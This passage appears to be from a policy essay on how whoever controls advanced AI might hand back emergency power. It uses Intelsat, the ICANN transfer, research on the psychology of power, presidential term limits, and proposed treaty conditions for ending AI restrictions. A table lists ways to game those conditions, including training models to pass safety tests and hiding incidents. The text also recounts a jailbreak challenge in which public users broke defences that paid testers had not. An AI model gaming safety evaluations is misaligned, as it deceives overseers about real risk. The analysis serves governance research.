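| Important decisions | The largest member's vote plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 after a delay | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after six years |
| Separate satellite networks | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

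With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still stop the other members from reaching two-thirds. But the board was meant to have about twenty governors, and a decision could also pass if all but three of them agreed, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore now needed three other governors on its side to block a decision.

The permanent treaty set much stricter terms for replacing COMSAT as manager than the interim treaty had set for replacing itself. COMSAT's contract ended in February 1979. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, the board had to begin a study of what should replace COMSAT, with reports from at least three consultancies in different parts of the world. A director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of its contract. The members had to settle the new organisation's structure by February 1978.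 The successor would therefore have been at work for two years before it took over, so COMSAT could not stay on by claiming that nobody else was ready, and the handover finished on time.

Governments privatized Intelsat in 2001, and ownership passed mostly to the telephone companies that had represented the member states. The Cold War was over, so the United States had less reason to court poor countries with cheap calls. Domestic satellites had begun to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat had lost its monopoly by the time it was privatized, so the governments gave up much less than they had held in 1973.

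### What the American government controlled on the internet

A computer finds a website by turning its name into a numerical address. The process starts from a short master list, the root zone file, which records who runs each top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. If a top-level domain is missing from the list, most people can't reach the sites under it. Someone also has to hand out blocks of addresses and keep track of the technical codes that let networks work together.

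American agencies had paid for this work since the internet was a military research project. In June 1998 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a plan to hand the work to a new private corporation. The plan, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), gave several reasons, including that a growing share of users lived abroad and wanted a say. The new corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), was founded in California that autumn.

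NTIA's draft plan had promised that the government would end its role "in no event later than" 30 September 2000. The final version kept the date but applied it only if the new corporation was established and stable. NTIA itself would judge whether that condition was met, and the plan had no legal force.

The date passed without a transfer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, one agreement with ICANN ran from 1998 to 2006 and another from 2006 to 2009, followed by a looser one that either side could leave. A separate contract let ICANN do the technical work while NTIA approved every change to the master list. In 2005 the Bush administration said that it would keep this role, with no end date. CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016) reproduced a statement in which NTIA called the eventual transfer the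 last step in a commitment supported by three administrations. That overstates the Bush administration's support, given its position in 2005.

The government had a respectable reason to wait. ICANN was chaotic in its early years and few people trusted it, Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these arguments for two decades, told Hendrix (2025) in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. The Commerce Department had wanted internet users to help elect the board. ICANN delayed the elections for three years, shut out the critics who won, and then abolished elections.

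### Snowden, the conditions and the fight in Washington

At a United Nations telecommunications conference in Dubai in December 2012, other governments criticised the United States for opposing government control of the internet while keeping a power over it that no other government had. By Mueller's account, this criticism persuaded the Obama administration to give up that power. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began six months later. The surveillance had nothing to do with ICANN, but it made any American control of the internet look suspicious. In October 2013 the main technical organisations, including ICANN, called for a faster move to a system in which all governments would take part as equals.

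NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would let the contract expire. RAND's *Net Gain* (2014) called this a shrewd way to defuse criticism of American influence. But NTIA would not accept a plan that gave its role to another government or an intergovernmental body, and before the transfer, ICANN had to become answerable to the people who depended on it. NTIA extended the contract by a year, to September 2016, while work on meeting these conditions continued.

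The new rules let a body representing ICANN's groups of users, companies, engineers and governments reject ICANN's budget, remove any director or the whole board, inspect its books, and start a binding independent review. The drafters tested the rules against 37 possible failures, such as bankruptcy or capture by one interest group. ICANN had resisted this kind of control for years, but accepted it because it wanted independence, which only NTIA could grant. NTIA would have lost this leverage on the day of the transfer.

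Opponents in Congress had more than two years to stop the transfer. They barred NTIA from spending money on it in the 2015 and 2016 budget years. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 to give Congress time to review the plan first, but the Senate never passed the bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who said the administration was handing the internet to Russia and China, wanted to forbid the transfer unless Congress passed a law approving it. Some people who did not oppose the transfer wanted to delay it to test the new rules, since the United States could not undo it.

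The contract would end unless NTIA renewed it, which helped those who wanted the government out. The spending ban was due to end at the same time, and Congress did not extend it. Four states then sued, arguing among other things that the government was giving away public property without Congress's consent. A federal judge in Galveston, Texas, refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) confirmed the expiration the same day.

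The transfer has lasted. In 2018 NTIA, by then under President Trump, asked the public whether it should reverse the transfer, but it did not try to. Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, argues in *New book declaring independence in cyberspace* (2025) that ICANN has kept the naming system out of power struggles between governments. The group is not neutral, since it supported the transfer, but the takeover by Russia or China that Cruz predicted has not happened.

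### Why the United States let go

The written promises only partly explain these handovers. Intelsat's treaty helped the allies by giving them a conference on a known date and principles that the United States had already accepted, but it could not make the United States sign anything. The 1998 promise to hand over the internet's naming system was fulfilled sixteen years late.

A better explanation for Intelsat is that everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. The United States cared most about the early decisions, above all the choice of a satellite that could serve the whole world. It got its way on those and in exchange gave up later influence, which it expected to lose anyway. Its position was the opposite of Fearon's rising state, because it expected to be weaker when the time came to keep its promise.

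Both systems also needed other countries' cooperation. A satellite link to Brazil is useless without a ground station there, and an international body, in which each country had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies. Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. Anyone can download the internet's master list, and it has authority only because network operators around the world choose to use it. If enough governments had ordered their networks to follow a different list, the United States would have controlled a list that only part of the world used.

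Finally, the United States lost little in the ICANN transfer. NTIA had never refused a change to the master list, the contract brought it no money, and ICANN is still a Californian corporation under American law. The law professor Kal Raustiala described what the government surrendered as "a vestige of U.S. control". Becker (2019), in *When public principals give up control over private agents*, treats the transfer as a puzzle because the government gave up both a source of power and its means of holding ICANN to account, but these facts make it less puzzling.

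The American armed forces had their own satellites, separate from Intelsat's. Western Europe had no rocket that could launch a communications satellite until 1979, so when France and Germany wanted to launch one in 1974, they had to use an American rocket and agree not to compete with Intelsat. The United States could still restrain its rivals after giving up its majority in Intelsat.

### Would the same reasons hold for AGI?

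MacAskill and Hadshar list four differences between satellites and AGI: AGI would bring larger benefits, its military uses would be more important, governments have been less involved in it so far, and the United States is more dependent on its allies. They conclude that Intelsat is still a useful model. But they mainly ask whether countries could agree to start a joint project. Some of the differences that help at the start would make it harder for the leading country to step back later.

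One difference is the size of the benefits. Satellite communications are worth about $23 billion a year, and the AI market was already worth more than $600 billion when they wrote. Larger benefits make it easier to attract partners, since even a small share would be valuable. But whoever holds a majority would also lose more by giving it up, whereas NTIA gave up a contract that earned it nothing.

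A more serious difference between Intelsat and AGI is military. Governments could share civilian satellites because their armed forces had separate ones. An AGI that can design a drug can probably also plan a cyberattack, so whoever controlled it could not easily hand over its civilian uses and keep its military ones. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest admitting only a few close allies, or giving most members limited access. Either would make the project easier to set up, but would leave most of the world with no part in the handover.

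Central control of AI could be easier to end because private companies develop AI. ICANN had been doing the technical work for years when its contract with the US government ended, so nothing stopped working when the government left. AI companies could take over from a central project in the same way, provided the project had not absorbed them.

Dependence on allies looks like the best safeguard. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands, so both have far more leverage over an American AGI project than any ally had over American satellites. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that this could change if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it had enough chips to develop AGI. Intelsat needed foreign ground stations for as long as it operated, while a project with enough chips and a working AGI might need nothing more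 from abroad. Model weights also work whether or not anyone else agrees to use them, unlike the internet's master list.

MacAskill and Hadshar also acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. This is a serious problem for MacAskill's treaty, which allows up to five years after AGI arrives to agree on permanent terms. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the American lead was shrinking. To do the same, an AGI project would have to settle its permanent terms before it had AGI, while it was still buying chips from its partners.

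## How holding power affects people and when they give it up

A person who sincerely promises to give up control of AI may still refuse when the time comes. Power may have changed them, or they may have sought the job because they wanted power. They may also have too much to lose by leaving by then, whatever their character. Careful selection helps if the wrong people seek power, but does much less if power changes whoever holds it. Neither selection nor a short term of office will persuade someone to leave if they expect to go to prison afterwards.

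### What power does to people

*Power, Approach and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, working paper 2000, journal article 2003) presents the best-known psychological theory of how power affects people. According to the theory, because powerful people can usually get what they want and seldom face punishment, they pay more attention to rewards, feel better, think more quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. People with little power watch for threats, consider what others want and hold back. If this is right, someone who controls AI would become more interested in what the AI could achieve and less attentive to the people waiting to take over.

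*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, combined 1,712 results from 269,534 participants and found good support for the theory. Power was more strongly linked to boldness and attention to rewards than to any loss of caution, and it affected behaviour mostly through people's emotions. Sabey compares power to caffeine in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), because it strengthens tendencies people already have, including helpfulness. Sturm and Antonakis (2013) similarly noted in *Interpersonal Power* that power can profoundly change people but also frees them to express themselves.

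Averaging hundreds of studies does not remove flaws that many of them share. Some compare people who have power with people who don't, so any difference may arise because bold people are more likely to gain power. Others give participants no real power and only ask them to remember having it or to hold a confident pose. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that such poses raised testosterone and risk-taking among 42 people. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, the poses made them feel more powerful but did not change their hormone levels or risk-taking.

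Other findings have also failed to replicate. In FORRT's catalogue of replications, the entry *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* records a 2019 attempt that found no effect of power on bold behaviour and only partly reproduced an effect on stereotyping. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* lists a failed attempt to confirm that power makes people with mixed feelings slower to act. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *权力接近−抑制行为理论*, a Chinese meta-analysis of 154 papers, found that feeling powerful predicts behaviour better than having power does. Having power also had the opposite direct effect, making people more inhibited, perhaps because it brings responsibility.

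### Paying to stay in control

A few experiments give people control over real money. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) recruited 504 people, mostly students in Zurich, and paired most of them as a "principal" and an "agent". The principal had the right to choose one of 36 cards. One card was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and a third paid both a small, certain amount. The other 33 paid nothing. Each player could spend points for a chance to see what was on the cards. Before they did so, the principal could irrevocably give the agent the right to choose.

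In two versions of the game, the principal's best card paid her 40 points and the agent's best card paid her 35, so she lost little by letting the agent choose. An agent who had the choice would also search harder. A principal who cared only about money would always have given up control, but principals did so only 35.5 per cent of the time in one version and 42.7 per cent in the other. Those who gave it up earned 30 and 45 per cent more, respectively, than those who didn't. Practice helped only a little. In a longer game with an even larger reward for giving up control, principals gave it up 56.5 per cent of the time in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

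Most principals would have earned more by giving up control even if the agents had worked only as hard as the principals predicted, so underestimating the agents does not fully explain why they kept it. Fehr and colleagues think the principals disliked being overruled. Some principals gave up control, discovered which card was best for them, and then watched the agent choose a different one. They were less likely to give up control in the next round than principals who had lost the same amount without knowing it. People who had run an AI project and then handed it over would be in a similar position, because they would know a great deal about the decisions others were now making.

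Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value control for its own sake. They found the point at which each person was indifferent between keeping control of a decision and giving it up. Later they asked the same people to value the two resulting gambles when control was no longer at stake. On average, people valued the gamble that came with giving up control about 17 per cent more, so they had wanted that much extra as compensation for losing the decision.

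A premium of this size affects the decision only when the choice is close. In the invented example of the one-year promise, keeping control was at first worth 50, and the holder was offered 60 to leave. A holder with a 17 per cent premium would want about 58, so the offer would barely be enough. A year later keeping control was worth 280, and the holder would have stayed even without the premium.

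People can want to keep control without wanting to dominate others. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three possible motives for wanting control in France and Japan: independence from others, power over them and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. A selection committee could therefore reject everyone who seemed to want power over others and still appoint someone unwilling to leave important decisions to anyone else.

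### Leaders who broke their own rule

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested whether power makes leaders take money from their followers. In their first experiment, 162 Swiss business students acted as leaders and divided money between themselves and others in the room. Leaders could take more for themselves, but their followers then lost more than the leaders gained. A leader with one follower and one selfish option had a 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly, compared with 78 per cent for a leader with three followers and a second, more lucrative selfish option.

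Participants in the second experiment first said what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option. Then 168 of them became leaders and made fifteen decisions each. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten they also received a more lucrative selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 81 per cent of those who gained power chose selfishly at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53 per cent of those who did not. Leaders who scored high on an honesty test behaved better at first, but gaining power still affected them.

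Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but their design also made selfishness more tempting. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, whereas three followers lost only 20 each. An extra option then tripled the leader's possible gain to 150 points. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent when the number of followers increased from one to three, and to 39 per cent when the extra option was added. The larger increase came with the larger reward, which could tempt even a leader whom power had not changed.

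### From students to people who run countries and companies

These experiments assigned power at random, so they can show cause and effect, which is very hard to establish with real rulers. They cannot show how large the effects would be outside the laboratory. The Zurich students earned about $35 in an hour, and the leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned $59 on average. A student who gives up a few dollars for control might not give up a billion. But a holder of advanced AI would rarely have to choose between control and money, because control would also bring money.

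Heads of state and company founders also differ from students in that they have usually spent years trying to get power. Emails made public in a later lawsuit describe a 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, wanted initial control of a planned for-profit company and said that this would change quickly. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, replied that although Musk had said he did not want to control AGI, the negotiations had shown how important absolute control was to him. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018. His co-founders could not know whether he would give up control, and nobody can know now.

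### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits provide better evidence about people with real power. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, tracked 234 leaders in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried. Roughly a third of the attempts failed, so a little over a fifth of the leaders who reached their limit got around it.

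None of these leaders simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds tried to amend it, and 40 per cent of those attempts failed. Some introduced a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, which worked every time. Others postponed elections or persuaded judges to reinterpret the term limit.

A few leaders backed successors they expected to control, but two-thirds of these attempts failed. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa supported Lenín Moreno, who won the presidency in 2017 and then held a referendum that stopped Correa from returning to office. An AI system trained to obey the person who formerly controlled it might be much more reliable than Moreno was.

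Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that had stopped a president's attempt to evade term limits, Colombia's Constitutional Court. Courts helped in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. Most of the failed attempts collapsed after widespread popular resistance, which a holder of superintelligence might be able to ignore because they would need less cooperation from others.

Sometimes the public wants the leader to stay. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins describe term limits as a way for a country to restrict its own ability to keep a popular leader. A body that had prevented an AI catastrophe could easily be popular, and its director could justify staying on by pointing to public demand.

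Leaders also think about what will happen to them after they leave. Archigos, a dataset built by Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza, records how national leaders since 1875 lost office and what happened to them in the following year. Leaders who left under the normal rules were much less likely to face exile, prison or death than those removed by force. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that fear of such punishment can prolong wars. A leader who expects prison or death after even a modest defeat has little more to lose from a total one, and so keeps fighting in the hope of winning. Someone who had broken the law while controlling AI would have a similar reason to take risks to stay in power. The effect of this fear is hard to measure, though, because leaders who fear punishment have often behaved worse in other ways.

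### Washington and Pinochet

George Washington gave up power twice. In March 1783 he talked his unpaid officers out of defying Congress, and in December he resigned as commander of the army and went home. In 1797 he left the presidency after two terms, although the Constitution then set no limit. His character surely mattered, but leaving was also easy for him. He was rich and admired, and had no reason to fear prosecution. Most of his army had gone home by the time he resigned in 1783.

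Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since the 1973 coup, left power against his will. His own constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should have eight more years as president, and he lost with about 44 per cent of the vote. According to the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, Pinochet asked the rest of the military junta for emergency powers that night, and they refused. Matthei had already told reporters that the opposition had won. Pinochet could not count on the other armed services, so trying to stay would have been dangerous.

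He also had good reason to think he could leave safely. A 1978 amnesty covered most of the crimes of his regime's first years. He remained head of the army for eight years after handing over the presidency in March 1990, and then became a senator for life. When prosecutors looked into payments to his son in 1993, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. But these protections did not bind foreign courts. British police arrested him in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, and he spent more than sixteen months in detention before Britain sent him home because of his health. He died in 2006 without a conviction.

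Pinochet's 1998 arrest was a victory for his victims, but it also showed other rulers that a promise of safety might not last. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found in 2018 that leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile at about the same rate as other leaders before 1998, but became much less likely to do so afterward.

### Choosing holders and letting them leave

Of the three explanations, what leaders lose by leaving has the strongest support from real cases, and good character is least able to overcome it. It still makes sense to choose people with a record of sharing decisions and giving up positions, if Sabey is right that power strengthens existing traits. But the honesty test in the Swiss experiment could not identify leaders who would resist a growing temptation, and no test given beforehand can reproduce the experience of controlling superintelligence. It would be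 easier to check whether candidates have a good career to return to and whether they own shares in the project.

Rotating leaders gives power less time to change each of them. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to accept a term limit if they can run again after a break, and that the break can give their rivals time to grow stronger. Chile has such a rule, and Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera alternated as president from 2006 to 2022, each handing over to the other on time. The directors of an AI project could also rotate, but this would not make the project itself temporary, because a government could replace the director every year and still keep control of AI for decades.

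Sharing power among several people makes it harder for one of them to stay, as it did for Pinochet in Chile. The junta could check him because the air force and navy had their own commanders and troops. Five directors who all depended on the same government for their jobs would be a much weaker check, and could agree among themselves to stay. Groups may be less attached to control than individuals, but perhaps only if their members get along. In experiments, teams that made decisions smoothly placed little value on control for its own sake, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly.

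A guarantee of safety gives the holder less to fear from leaving, but the successor may break it once the holder is weak. Pinochet's safety in Chile depended partly on his command of the army. If the people who controlled AI kept enough power to protect themselves in this way, they would not really have handed over control. A law could instead protect officials from prosecution for honest mistakes made during the emergency, and cancel that protection if they stayed past the end date. Every country where they might face trial would have to agree to it in advance. The protection should not cover serious crimes, because officials who expect a pardon for everything have less reason to behave well. Officials who had committed such crimes would still have a strong reason to stay, so the project's overseers would need to discover abuses early, while they could still remove the people responsible.

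## Deciding when an AI emergency is over

Even those willing to give up control of AI have to know when it is safe to do so. An AI emergency may have no clear event, such as an armistice, to mark its end, and whether it is over depends partly on whether models that nobody has built yet would be dangerous.

### Why the end may be hard to see

AI capabilities are rising at an uneven rate. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Anyone who approved safeguards in 2025 based on the earlier trend would have expected them to last much longer than they probably will.

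A cap on the computing power used in training would slow this progress but not stop it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A thousandfold fall would take a little over six years at the slowest rate and about 20 months at the fastest. Officials who don't know the rate can't tell how long a cap will keep people safe.

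A period without serious accidents is hard to interpret because it may only mean that the restrictions are working. Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger remains, and that if it does, the restrictions give a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a serious accident in any one year. One year without an accident should then lower their estimate that the danger remains from 50 to 49 per cent, and five such years should lower it to 44 per cent. Officials would learn even less from each year if the restrictions worked better.

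Whoever holds emergency control over AI may also control the evidence about whether the emergency is over. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed. Even full publication might not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

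In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. A government project could more easily refuse such access by calling its work a military secret.

### Conditions for loosening a limit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) contains the most detailed discussion of how restrictions on AI might end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train an AI model, and that none of them can remotely switch off the others' data centres. They could raise the cap in steps. A relaxation condition is a stated fact or decision that allows such a step, and a termination condition ends the agreement.

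Finke judges conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: does the condition track the real danger, even when people try to manipulate it?
2. Preservation of sovereignty: can a government that changes its mind leave lawfully?
3. Verifiability: can everyone tell whether the condition has been met?
4. Precedent: has something similar worked in earlier treaties?

He rates seven options, including having no condition. Their order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

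| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
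| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Some of these ratings look generous. Finke rates an absence of incidents "medium" for accuracy, although he doubts that a safe record under restrictions would continue without them. He rates it "high" for verifiability, although he admits that people may disagree about whether an AI or its user caused the harm. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

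Only progress in preparedness rates highly for accuracy. Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as sudden unemployment. Governments could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen far enough, or require specific evidence, such as a mathematical proof of an upper limit on how often an AI produces harmful output, or a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain. Finke prefers to let a new organisation write the conditions later rather than recommend a particular test himself. That option has no rating on the criterion he considers most important.

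He looked for precedents in nine arms-control and environmental treaties, but none defined when its purpose would be achieved. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the treaty had no end date, and has twice announced its departure from the Paris climate agreement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still do not accept that it has lawfully left.

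Finke models his AI agreement on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with binding limits, and no country has left either treaty. Finke's agreement would reverse the order, with restrictions from the first day and research into how to lift them. That makes sense for a fast-moving danger, but it changes who gains from delay. If talks had failed after 1985, companies would have remained free to make ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas failed talks during the AI agreement's term would leave the cap in place.

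His agreement would last five years. During that time the new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering catastrophic misuse, catastrophic social change and AI that escapes human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

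The most natural reading of the plan is that the agreement ends unless its members agree to extend it, so it deals with deadlock better than MacAskill's interim treaty does. But a government that wanted to resume building stronger AI could just reject every proposal until the agreement expired. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk, but they think it might be too short and want governments to prepare for a much longer one.

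The four months are based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That example is awkward because the treaty let any member end it after 1936 with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty on the earliest date allowed.

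### How people could game the conditions

Companies would have a reason to meet a condition without becoming any safer, and those who benefit from restrictions would have a reason to keep anyone from meeting it. Several of the tactics in the table come from Finke, and the rest follow from how the conditions work.

| Condition | To get an early end | To prevent an end |
|---|---|---|
| None, so every member must consent | Claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed | Refuse consent |
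| Fixed time limit | Prepare chips for the final day and lobby against renewal | Spread alarm just before the vote |
| Extraordinary events | Help an outsider build a data centre, then cite the threat | Deny that the event counts |
| No incidents | Hide incidents or blame users | Cause an incident |
| Global project | Create one in name only | Refuse to join, if the condition requires one's membership |
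| Preparedness | Train models to pass the test, or choose friendly experts | Keep asking for more evidence, or cut funding for safety research |
| Conditions written later | Reject every draft until time runs out | Write conditions nobody can meet |

A preparedness test can give the wrong result even when nobody cheats. Finke describes an AI system that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. They often obtained harmful answers, but none got past its defences on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people got past them on all ten within five days. If the condition had been that no paid tester could succeed on all ten questions, the system would have met it despite this weakness.

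The choice of what to measure creates further openings. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI companies base shared safety standards on a model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. Companies would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour much better, for example with a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. This would tie relaxing the limit to preparedness.

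Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore make its models much more capable while staying within the limit. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which might close some of these gaps.

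### What each mistake would cost

No condition removes all doubt, so whoever decides must weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the danger remains. In this invented example, ending control too early costs 50 and continuing it needlessly costs 1. The expected cost of ending control is 50p, and the expected cost of continuing is 1 − p. Ending is better only when

50p < 1 − p, or p < 1/51,

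which is about 2 per cent.

Needless control could do more harm than this, because a holder who stays for another year may become harder to remove. If the risk of entrenchment raises that harm to 10, control should end when p falls below 10/60, or about 17 per cent. In general, if ending too early does harm E and continuing needlessly does harm C, the threshold is C/(C + E).

The end date can therefore depend on the judge's values. Suppose the chance that danger remains starts at 40 per cent and halves every year, reaching 10 per cent after two years and 1.25 per cent after five. With yearly reviews, a judge who rates the harm of needless control at 1 would end control after five years, while one who rates it at 10 would end it after two, even though both agree about the evidence.

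People who distrust the holder have a reason to end control while there is still roughly a one-in-six chance of danger. If they could reasonably expect the holder to give up control later, they could set the harm of continuing closer to 1 and keep the restrictions until AI was much safer. A credible commitment to hand back control therefore helps safety as well as freedom.

Judges may also disagree about p. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views of AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. These forecasts are a rough substitute for p, but at either of the thresholds above, the worried group would continue control and the sceptics would end it. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, so whoever appoints the judge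 could decide the outcome before anyone examines the evidence.

### Whether governments could restore control

Ending control too early would do less harm if governments could correct the mistake. If they could restore the restrictions in time to prevent four-fifths of the harm, it would fall from 50 to 10 in the example. With the harm from needless control still at 1, they could then end control once p fell below 9 per cent.

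Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Those first five include better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it, and the largest openly available models fill only about a terabyte. A government that ended control too early could close the big data centres again, but it could not be sure of removing a dangerous model, because nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone.

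Governments also might not recognize a point of no return in time. Barnett sees no clear ones, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

He is writing about governments that have not yet restricted AI, but governments could also keep these measures after restrictions end. Keeping them would make a mistake easier to correct, but it would also leave somebody with a register of the world's AI chips and the power to inspect them, which is a large part of the control that was supposed to end. Governments could compromise by raising the training cap first and ending chip monitoring last. Even a small increase in the cap could be too much, though, if it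 let someone train a model that nobody could contain.

### Who should decide

The holder of emergency power knows the most about its own systems but also has the strongest interest in whether the emergency is judged to be over. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest model had probably not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that these judgements can both be true, because one concerned a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic used its discretion to report that it had reached a warning threshold, but a holder of emergency power could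 use the same discretion to justify keeping that power, by citing models that did not yet exist.

Vague rules give whoever holds control even more freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down a company that promised to pause development "when necessary" without specifying what would trigger a pause.

A legislature has a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters can remove its members. But legislators who fear blame for an accident may act as if the harm from ending control too early were 500 instead of 50, which would lower the threshold from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would counter this tendency by making control harder to extend.

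Courts can make a government give reasons and produce documents, but judges are reluctant to declare an emergency over. When Britain's highest court ruled against the detention of foreign terrorism suspects in 2004, eight of the nine judges still accepted that there was an emergency. Judges would probably defer even more to a government that claimed to know what an unreleased AI could do.

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared and ended the Covid-19 emergency on the advice of an expert committee. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency on 30 January 2020. According to WHO (2023), countries outside China had then reported fewer than 100 cases and no deaths. At its fifteenth meeting, on 4 May 2023, the committee advised him that it was time to move to long-term management of the disease, and he announced the end of the emergency the next day.

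Covid-19 was still dangerous when WHO declared the emergency over. Global Issues' *WHO chief declares end to COVID-19 as a global health emergency* (2023) quoted Tedros as saying that it had killed someone every three minutes during the previous week, or more than 3,000 people. In the committee's report, WHO (2023) still rated the global risk as high, and Tedros was concerned that countries were reporting much less data. But the committee's criteria did not require the danger to be gone. The committee had to consider whether Covid-19 was still an extraordinary event, could spread between countries and might need a coordinated international response. Members concluded that the virus was no longer unusual or unexpected and that health services could manage it as a continuing problem.

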